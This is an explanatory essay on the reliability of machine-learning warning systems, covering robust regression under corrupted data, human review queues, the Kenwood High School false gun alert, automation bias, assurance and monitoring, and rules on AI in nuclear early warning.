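Confidence scores come with no guarantee, and someone who tampers with the training data can distort them. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied models that answer only when the answer is provably correct under stated assumptions. Most of that work concerns yes-or-no answers. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (Blum and Nguyen, 2026) extends it to numerical predictions, such as flood height.

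Their method computes a range instead of a single prediction. It assumes that at most b training examples are corrupt and that the true rule is *L-Lipschitz*, meaning its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The range contains exactly the values that such a rule could predict while agreeing with all but at most b of the examples.

Each training example with value y at distance d from the new input limits the prediction to between y − Ld and y + Ld. For example, a town might predict a river's peak from four past storms, with L equal to one metre per unit of distance.

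| Past storm | Peak level | Distance from the new storm | Limits on the new peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 m | 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 m |
| B | 3.2 m | 0.4 | 2.8 to 3.6 m |
| C | 2.8 m | 0.6 | 2.2 to 3.4 m |
| D | 3.4 m | 1.0 | 2.4 to 4.4 m |

If all four records are sound, the peak must lie within all four ranges, so it will be between 2.8 and 3.4 metres. If one record may be corrupt, the range runs from the second-highest lower limit to the second-lowest upper limit, or 2.5 to 3.5 metres. If two may be corrupt, it is 2.4 to 3.6 metres. If the town floods at 2.45 metres, the system can guarantee that a flood will occur when up to one record may be corrupt, but it has to abstain when two may be.

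This shortcut works when no two records contradict each other. Blum and Nguyen also give an example with a contradiction. With L equal to 1, two training examples at distance 1 from the new input have the values 10 and −10, and a third at distance 10 has the value 0. No permitted rule fits the first two, so at least one of them is corrupt. If only one is, the prediction must be between 9 and 10 or between −10 and −9. An ordinary model might average the examples and predict about 0, which is wrong in either case. A warning system with its threshold at 0 should abstain.

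Without contradictions, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. With them, it grows as n² + b⁴, which is still manageable if b is small.

The method assumes that every sound record matches the true rule exactly, so ordinary measurement errors count as corruption. It also assumes that the builder knows L. If L were two metres in the river example, the range would be 2.4 to 4.0 metres even with perfect records, and the system would have to abstain. Photographs differ from each other in so many pixels that the ranges would probably be too wide to use, so the method suits detectors with a few well-understood readings. It also doesn't protect against false readings that arrive after training.

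### When "undecided" costs time

A fire keeps burning or a missile keeps flying while a person reviews an undecided case, and the rule for setting thresholds can include the harm from this delay. Suppose again that a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1%. Suppose also that a human review always gives the right answer and does a tenth as much harm as a false alarm, plus additional harm D from the delay if the event is real. If p is the probability that the event is real and a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − p for an immediate alarm, 99p for silence, and 0.1 + pD for a review.

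| Harm from the delay (D) | Probabilities at which a review is the cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% to 90% |
| 20 | 0.13% to 4.3% |
| 60 | 0.26% to 1.5% |
| 90 | none |

Nearly every alarm is worth reviewing when delay does no harm, but none is when delay does almost as much harm as a miss, even if the reviewer is perfect. Reviewing earthquake alerts is not worth the delay because the shaking arrives within seconds. In Falcone and colleagues' fictional missile-warning scenario, a two-minute review would use up all the time the sergeant has to make his report.

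A reversible first step can reduce the harm from waiting. For example, a dispatcher can send one fire engine while someone studies the picture, then call it back if there is no fire. The system also needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. If it drops them, an attacker can hide a fire by keeping the reviewers busy, and if it orders evacuations instead, the attacker can use the same tactic to force a needless one. It might be reasonable to send an engine when nobody has reviewed a picture of possible smoke, but a missile warning that nobody has reviewed should never lead to a launch.

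### How many reviewers the system needs

If a model scores one image a minute from each of 200 cameras, it processes 12,000 images an hour. If the screen for unfamiliar inputs rejects 1% of them, people receive 120 images an hour to review. At two minutes per image, that work fully occupies four reviewers.

In practice, four reviewers are too few. Rejected pictures arrive irregularly and reviewers can't work ahead during quiet spells, so the queue tends to keep growing. Standard queueing formulas, which assume random arrivals and review times, give an average wait of about 66 seconds with five reviewers and 17 seconds with six. Filling five posts day and night takes 21 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

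The work would also be monotonous. If one rejected picture in 10,000 shows smoke, a reviewer who checks 30 an hour will see a real fire about once every eight working weeks.

An attacker can overload the reviewers without causing the detector to misclassify any event. One camera produces 60 pictures an hour. If the attacker makes all of them look unfamiliar, the five reviewers receive almost 180 pictures an hour but can handle only 150. After four hours, a new picture waits about three-quarters of an hour. If the attacker does this to ten cameras, the wait reaches nearly four hours after one hour. If the screen rejects a picture of a real fire somewhere else, that picture joins the same queue.

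The builder can limit the damage by grouping rejections. After several in a row from one camera, the system could trigger a single inspection of that camera instead of 60 reviews an hour. The system then has to record the camera as out of action and monitor the area another way, because otherwise the attacker has left the area unmonitored. Keeping one reviewer free for the other cameras also helps. Relaxing the screen when reviewers are busy would be dangerous, since an attacker could overload them first and then send the important input.

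Some schools already handle loads on this scale. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that scanners in 27 Baltimore City high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert for about 30% of them. That is about 156 alerts per school, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers. If each check took 30 seconds, a school would need about 78 minutes of staff time every morning.

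School officials said the scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next, and suggested that the scanners were deterring people from bringing weapons. A scanner that missed weapons would produce the same record. The Federal Trade Commission has alleged that the manufacturer's scanners missed weapons in schools on several occasions.

### A cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School

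Schools in surrounding Baltimore County use a different product, Omnilert, which searches security-camera images for guns. Omnilert's own staff check an image before forwarding it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff should then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and some other employees also receive alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

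On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a ride home after football practice. He was holding a crisp packet. The school system's statement gives these times:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues a gun alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
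- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police arrived with guns drawn, and the footage described in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows them handcuffing and searching the student, who had no weapon. Accounts differ on how they treated his friends. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says officers detained all four teenagers and searched one, while the students' lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, says they handcuffed and searched all four.

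The reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal acted without knowing this, according to Maryland's Inspector General for Education, as reported by The Banner. The alert had gone to five people in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in, which on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds.

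The lawsuit, filed in November 2026, claims that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, all the original recipients got a cancellation notice and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the student more than ten minutes later. No court has ruled on these claims.

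Under either account, the picture and its cancellation could reach people separately, because a screenshot stays the same after reviewers cancel the alert it came from. The number of recipients increased the risk. If a dozen people receive an alert only for awareness, and each has a 5% chance of overlooking the cancellation, there is a 46% chance that at least one will.

The Inspector General recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and holding training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original training had taken place, because nobody produced attendance logs. The app will help only if a cancellation appears on the same screen as the picture, however far the user zooms in. A forwarded alert should open the current record, not a copy of the image. The dispatcher could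 check that record before a dangerous response such as sending armed police.

The school system could also wait for the reviewers before telling anyone else. At Kenwood, that would have prevented the police response. In a real shooting, the principal would be warned up to two minutes later, so the choice again depends on the harm from delay.

A principal who has seen a gun in a corridor needs a way to reopen a cancelled alert, though the request should go to the people who cancelled it. Omnilert wrote in a statement about the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which goes too far as an absolute rule. The school system now tells administrators to contact senior safety or school officials if they have concerns about an alert.

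Human review can also fail by confirming a false alarm. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes a system from another company, ZeroEyes, whose analysts check each detection before notifying a school or the police. The detector mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, the analysts apparently missed the error, and the school locked down.

### Whether experts notice altered images

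As Danks argued, people can catch many attacks by looking at the picture themselves. This does not work when the attacker changes what the picture shows.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this harder case with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a model to recognise breast cancer, then used generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into healthy images and remove it from others. Before the alterations, the model correctly classified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without it. The alterations changed its classification of 42 of those 44 and 209 of those 319, or 69% overall.

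Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, or said they were unsure. In the main sessions, half of the images were fake. The radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

The radiologists also doubted real images. In one session, the researchers showed them 100 real mammograms without saying whether any were fake. The two most accurate radiologists recognised 89% and 92% as real, while another recognised only 60%. Later, all five studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with a third image showing the difference. Two of them then became significantly worse at recognising real images, so brief training can evidently make people more suspicious without making them better at telling real images from fakes.

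The base rate matters here as much as it does for automatic screens. If one image in 10,000 were fake, a radiologist who caught 71% of fakes and doubted 5% of real images would doubt about 700 real images for each fake caught.

The study does not measure automation bias, because the radiologists did not diagnose the patients. They also worked with reduced-resolution images and no medical records. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier scans and a patient's history could reveal that an image had been entirely replaced. The model was also fairly weak, since it missed 40% of the unaltered images that showed cancer. The experiment is good evidence that a convincing change can get past both a model and an expert who sees only the image, but it doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses would follow.

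### Who defers to the machine

A reviewer who usually agrees with the detector adds little protection. Suppose a detector sends 1,000 alerts, of which ten are real. An independent reviewer who cancels 95% of the false alerts lets about 50 through. If automation bias leads the reviewer to accept half of the alerts they would otherwise have cancelled, about 520 false alerts get through.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied who is likely to show automation bias. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents had to identify aircraft with a decision aid, either a person or an AI. The researchers described some aids as highly competent and others as less so.

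In one survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be also affected the answers. A short course that takes a new operator from no knowledge of AI to a little could therefore make them more likely to accept a false alarm. However, the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not follow anyone through training.

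Horowitz and Kahn studied the general public partly because they saw no reason to expect soldiers to perform this task differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. In its experiment, a group from the United States Military Academy had a better-calibrated view of AI than the public and was less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and argues that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. The comparison alone can't show that training made the difference, because an academy also selects its students. An experiment also doesn't reproduce the conditions of a duty officer working a night shift.

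An organisation's habits influence even well-trained operators. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Errors in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Horowitz and Kahn also say earlier research has firmly established that time pressure increases automation bias. Operators therefore tend to use less independent judgment when a warning system gives them less time to respond.

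At Kenwood, the trained reviewers overruled the machine's alert almost at once, so the case doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias. The failure came from someone outside the review who had received the alert but had not noticed the reviewers' decision.

### What the reviewer should see

Withholding doubtful alarms reduces reviewers' work and may preserve their trust in the alarms that remain. But if a withheld alarm was real, nobody knows that the system missed an event. Suppose the system drops the 500 weakest of those 1,000 alerts, and one of them is real. If a review is again a tenth as bad as a false alarm, dropping them avoids the equivalent of 50 false alarms but causes a miss as bad as 99, so it does more harm than good. Withholding alarms also makes it easier to hide an event, because the attacker only has to make an alarm look doubtful. A builder who withholds alarms should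 store them and have someone examine a random sample.

Showing reasons with an alarm can direct a reviewer to the right part of a picture, but a plausible reason can also make a false alarm more convincing. After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the packet's color and the way the student held it (Campus Safety Magazine, *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*, 2025). The Inspector General concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the packet. Either explanation would have sounded reasonable on an alert screen. If an attacker has altered the input, an explanation that the same model computes from that input may also be wrong. A useful reason is one the reviewer can check separately, such as a claim that the smoke has drifted east over the last three pictures.

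A confidence figure can mislead in the same way. According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert carried a rating of 90%. Yet the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in the county's schools had required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents this as a 99% false-positive rate, which is not quite the same, since an alert about a guard's real gun would be correct but need no response. Still, a recipient who took 90% as the chance of a dangerous gunman would have been badly misled. The share of similar past alerts that needed a response would be more informative, though it would still describe ordinary inputs and not attacks.

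Giving reviewers the raw data lets them disagree with the detector for reasons of their own. The Kenwood reviewers needed less than two minutes with the picture to reject the alarm, and the officers who studied it after the search also thought the object looked more like a bag. But the principal enlarged the same image and still reported it, and the analysts in Florida forwarded the clarinet alert. Raw data takes time and skill to read, especially when it is radar returns rather than photographs, and it offers little protection against an altered scene as convincing as the fake mammograms. Without it, however, operators have only the machine's output to go on, and they won't be able to check every kind of alarm as Stanislav Petrov did, by reasoning about the size of a plausible attack.

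When there are a few minutes to spare, it is probably safest to show the reviewer the raw data and record their judgment before showing the detector's result. The system can then show that result with any reasons the reviewer can check and the record of similar alerts. This takes longer than simply approving the detector's result, so the builder has to allow for the extra time when calculating how many reviewers to employ.

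It also measures automation bias directly. The builder can mix in old cases with known answers, attach a wrong verdict to some of them, and count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgment after seeing that verdict. These test cases must be impossible to forward as real alarms, or the exercise could repeat NORAD's false alarm of 1979.

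## Judging whether the system can be relied on in service

Someone has to decide whether the finished system goes into service, usually from evidence that its builder collected. An assessor can ask the builder to present that evidence as an *assurance case*, a written argument that splits one large claim about the system into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, takes this approach. Part of a case for a wildfire camera network might look like this:

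| Claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network raises at most 50 false alarms a year | Counts from a year of silent running | There was no major dust storm that year |
| It reports 90% of visible fires within ten minutes | Comparison with maps of burnt land | The maps leave out small fires |
| Someone who controls one camera can't hide a fire that another camera sees | Attacks on the whole system by an outside team | The team had one week and no access to the fusion software |
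| A person reviews every rejected picture within five minutes | A test with a flood of unfamiliar pictures | The test took place on a fully staffed weekday |
| Crews still get reports if the detector fails | A drill with the detector switched off | The network has doubled in size since the drill |

Filling in the last column is most of the assessor's work, since builders tend to look for evidence that supports their claims. The case should state the error rates on ordinary inputs and the largest amount of tampering the system must withstand. It should also list the conditions in which the system is known to fail, because a builder with no such list has probably not looked for failures. ShakeAlert's developers, for example, have reported that it performed poorly off Cape Mendocino, where it has few stations.

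Results for the model alone are not enough to show that a system is reliable in service. At Kenwood High School, armed police responded to a false gun alarm even though reviewers had correctly rejected it. A test that ended with the reviewers' decision would have counted this case as a success.

The attack results should come from adaptive attacks by people who do not work for the builder. It also helps to know when they found each successful attack. If a team worked for four weeks and found three of its eight successful attacks in the last week, it would probably have found more in a fifth week.

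According to *Science of Safe AI*, a model that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. An assessor can check a camera-based smoke detector for this by editing the smoke out of pictures that set off an alarm. If the edited pictures still set it off, the detector was responding to something other than the smoke.

### What an alarm-free record proves

Suppose a system has run for n years without a false alarm. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of this is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn is about 3. A true rate above about 3/n a year would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n a year.

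To show with 95% confidence that false alarms happen less than once in ten years, the system must run for about 30 years without one. If it has one false alarm, the requirement rises to about 47 years, and with two it rises to 63. A good system can often fail this test. If its true rate is one false alarm every 20 years, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of running for 30 years without any. At one every 100 years, the chance is 74%.

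Thirty identical systems can accumulate 30 system-years in one calendar year, but they will have operated through only one winter and one fire season. They may also share a software fault that appears only under conditions that did not occur that year. Running 30 systems for one year therefore provides weaker evidence about anything that varies from year to year than running one system for 30 years, though it provides better evidence about differences between sites.

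The bound also assumes that the system stays the same. If the builder retrains the model every month, each version accumulates only 2.5 system-years of experience across 30 systems. Even if a version raises no false alarms, its bound is then 1.2 a year, twelve times the target. Some of the older experience may still be relevant after a small update, but the builder has to make a separate case for counting it.

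If a system's warning could lead to a nuclear launch, a buyer might want it to raise a false alarm less than once in 10,000 years. Demonstrating that would take 30,000 alarm-free years, so the evidence has to come from the design: a different kind of sensor, officers who can read the raw data, and a response that someone can cancel. The system's reliability then depends mostly on causes that affect several of these safeguards at once, as the earlier calculations for two sensors showed.

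An alarm-free record is almost no evidence of how well a system resists attacks. Thirty years without an alarm could mean that nobody could fool the system or that nobody tried. Counting failed attacks instead of years doesn't solve this, because a real attacker will look for a method that works. If 60 test attacks all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 5% on the chance of success, but only for an attacker who picks methods at random from the ones the testers used.

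### Monitoring and how quickly it works

Conditions will change after acceptance, so the assessor should also examine how the operators would detect the change. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which engineers monitor a model continuously, retrain it as the data change and record every version. But as *Science of Safe AI* points out, nobody knows the right answer while the system is running. Most checks therefore measure something other than the error rate.

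The next table shows roughly how long each check must run to have a 90% chance of detecting the change. The times are for a network of 200 cameras, counting only one picture per camera per hour because pictures taken a minute apart are nearly identical. The false-alarm row uses the once-a-minute detector from earlier.

| Check | Change | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness of one camera's pictures | Shifts by half its normal variation | 3 days |
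| Share of all pictures with a score above 0.5 | Doubles from 1% to 2% | Less than a day |
| One planted test event a day | Catch rate falls from 99% to 50% | 4 days |
| One planted test event a day | Catch rate falls from 99% to 90% | 2 months |
| Number of false alarms | Doubles from 5.3 to 10.6 a year | More than 2 years |
| Comparison with maps of burnt land | Any large rise in misses | End of the fire season |

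Checks on inputs and scores are fast because they use every picture. They show that something has changed but not whether the detector now makes more errors. For example, a week of haze can shift the brightness of every picture without causing any misses. These checks are also poor at finding deliberate tampering, since altering one picture barely changes an average over thousands.

A *planted test event* is a recorded or simulated event that operators insert into the live data to see whether the system reports it. Planted events measure misses directly, and inserting ten a day would shorten the two months in the table to about six days. They test only the part of the system after the point where they are inserted. A recorded plume added to the data stream will set off the alarm even if the camera's lens is covered in mud, so the operators also need an occasional controlled burn. The planted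 events must also vary, because a detector that recognises the same twenty recordings could pass every day while missing new fires.

Confirmed labels arrive late, and some never arrive. If an operator wrongly dismisses an alarm, the record may list the picture as smoke-free. Retraining the detector on that record teaches it to repeat the operator's mistake. It is safer to mark pictures from dismissed alarms as unconfirmed until other evidence comes in.

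When a check finds a problem, the logs should help investigators tell an attack from a fault. They should record the sensor's original reading, the input the detector received, the model version, the score, the threshold and what the operator did. If the original reading differs from the detector's input, something changed it on the way. If they match, investigators can run the same input through the previous version of the model. If only the new version makes the error, the update is the likely cause. If both versions make it, the likely cause is the scene, the sensor or a weakness they share. These comparisons narrow the search but don't prove intent. The logs should be stored where an intruder in the warning system can't edit them.

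The operators also need a system to use while they investigate, and they can restore the previous version within minutes if it is still installed and ready to run. This *rollback* undoes a bad update but does not help with a dirty lens, a drought or an attack that works on both versions. Before each update, the builder should also check that the new version still handles the cases the old one got right, which Cinà and colleagues call *non-regressiveness*. For example, the old version might miss 20 of 1,000 recorded fires and the new one only ten. If the old version caught six of those ten, dispatchers who have learned where it fails will not expect the new one to miss those six.

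If no version of the detector can be trusted, the *fallback* is whatever works without it, and its limits can be severe. If each of the 200 cameras sends one picture a minute and a person needs two seconds to check each picture, seven people would have to watch without a break. A weather centre that runs a physical simulation alongside its learned model has a much better fallback because forecasters use the simulation every day. An attacker may deliberately make the detector fail if the fallback is easier to fool, so the threat model should include the fallback.

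### What current rules require

In March 2025, NIST, the American standards institute, published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the attacker's aim, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. An assessor can use it as a checklist to find, for example, that a builder tested the system against altered inputs but not against poisoned training data. Use of the taxonomy is voluntary, and it does not set a pass mark.

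Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The article does not specify error rates. Makers must also take suitable measures against poisoned data and adversarial inputs. If a system keeps learning in use, they must limit the risk that its biased outputs distort its later training. A smoke detector that only alerts a dispatcher might not be classed as high-risk.

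These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a missile-warning detector.

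Aviation regulators have mainly published plans and guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that finish learning before approval from models that keep learning in flight. European guidance is that applicants should define the conditions in which a model will operate and show that the training data cover them. Builders of ground-based warning systems could usefully do the same, because operators would then have a written statement of the conditions outside which the test results no longer apply.

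Medical-device rules offer the most practical way to handle updates. The US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews many devices before sale, lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make them without a new application. However, US law exempts some software that only supports a clinician's decision. *Science of Safe AI* reports that established trial methods often don't suit models trained on complex and constantly changing data, and that any new patient may be unlike those in the training data.

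None of these documents sets a general limit on how many false alarms or misses a warning system may have, so the buyer still has to state one.

### Whether "human control" covers warning data

Governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, but most concern the decision to use the weapons. Suppose the fictional sergeant described by Falcone and colleagues receives an alarm from learned software and can't see the raw readings. He passes the alarm on, officers brief the president, and the president orders a launch. A person has made the decision, but everything that person knew about the attack came from the software.

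In November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that people would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sergeant's case would comply with that statement and with India's position, which its delegate set out at the United Nations in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. France and Britain have a broader policy that also covers actions "critical to informing" the decision.

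The broadest text with wide support is the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (December 2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and warns of misleading outputs and automation bias. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and every other nuclear-armed state abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

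WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that in December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons listed early-warning systems among those in which AI could raise nuclear risks. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference.

| Text | What people must control | Whether it covers learned processing of warning data |
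|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| India, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision | Probably, if they consider the processing critical |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Arguably, but it doesn't mention warning |
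| Parties to the ban treaty, 2026 | Nuclear weapons | It names early warning as a source of risk |

The UN resolution may cover warning, because some writers, including Falcone and colleagues, treat early warning as part of command and control. Even then, "oversight" could mean only that a sergeant watches a screen. The narrow promises leave out the stage that worries many specialists. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decisions.

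A promise that covered warning systems would have to be more specific. It could require, for instance, that officers always have some sensor readings that bypass the learned model, and that the model's output alone never starts an alert. Such a promise would be hard to verify, because no state is likely to let a rival inspect its warning software.

American legislation has the same gap. According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that Congress dropped a Senate proposal to speed up an AI platform that would fuse data for early warning among missile-defence systems. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that, for 2027, a House committee approved a programme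 for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. A Senate bill summarised by PolicyRisk would ban the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch and require testing and oversight rules for AI in weapons. These last two measures were still proposals in 2026, and the weapons rules might not cover a warning detector, since it is not itself a weapon.

Diplomats are still looking for a common approach. The conference that reviewed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended in May 2026 without agreement, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. In October, the UN's disarmament research institute announced a new forum on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that all five major nuclear powers helped to fund the centre that will run it. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, said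 that AI was entering so many areas, including early warning, that it was hard to say at which point people would lose control. He also pointed to a proposed system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI problems that threaten national security. Such a system might help during a false alarm if it worked within minutes.

### Learned tools in missile warning

The best argument for these tools is that people have too much data and too little time. Falcone and colleagues, who are mostly critical, accept that machine learning would relieve some of the pressure from growing amounts of radar and intelligence data. If software sorted the readings in five seconds instead of a minute, an officer with two minutes to report would have almost twice as long to think. Better analysis might also prevent a misunderstanding. The New Republic reports that officials of Rhombus, an American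 company that sells forecasting software to the military, say it helped to calm tensions between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

Builders have very few real launches for training and testing, and years of correct "no attack" reports can't make up for that shortage. Falcone and colleagues expect such a record to convince operators and decision makers that the system is more accurate than it is.

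Other performance figures can be just as hard to interpret. According to The New Republic, Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. A 78% accuracy rate could be excellent or useless, depending on what the software was predicting. An assessor would need to know how many of the predicted events happened, what share of all such events the software predicted, and who decided which predictions were accurate.

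Forecasts also can't be checked against other sensors, a safeguard that exposed several Cold War false alarms. Radar can show whether a missile is in flight, but not whether someone will launch one tomorrow. The New Republic is most concerned about this use, because a wrong prediction could lead to a strike on missiles that nobody was about to fire. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, has called the widespread use of AI to track other countries' nuclear forces especially destabilising.

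The case for learned tools is much stronger when they add a source of evidence than when they replace one. A program that draws an officer's attention to an odd radar track can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as the officer can look at the track. If the program instead hides tracks from the officer, it has to be much more reliable, and there are too few launches available to demonstrate that it is.

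How reliable the warning must be also depends on what a president would do with it. The United States adopted the option to launch under attack in 1979, when planners feared that a surprise strike would destroy its land-based missiles. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of these missiles would probably survive. If that is right, a president could wait for better evidence, and a false alarm from a learned detector would be much less dangerous. Changing the policy might therefore reduce the risk more than any improvement to the detector, but it would require confidence that the president or a successor could still give orders after an attack.

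Missile defence may leave no time to wait. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that Golden Dome has "an autonomous element", a space-based interceptor that he hoped could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he also said the department's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". An officer would have less time to check that alarm than the fictional sergeant's two minutes. A promise limited to decisions about using nuclear weapons would not cover firing an interceptor at a missile.
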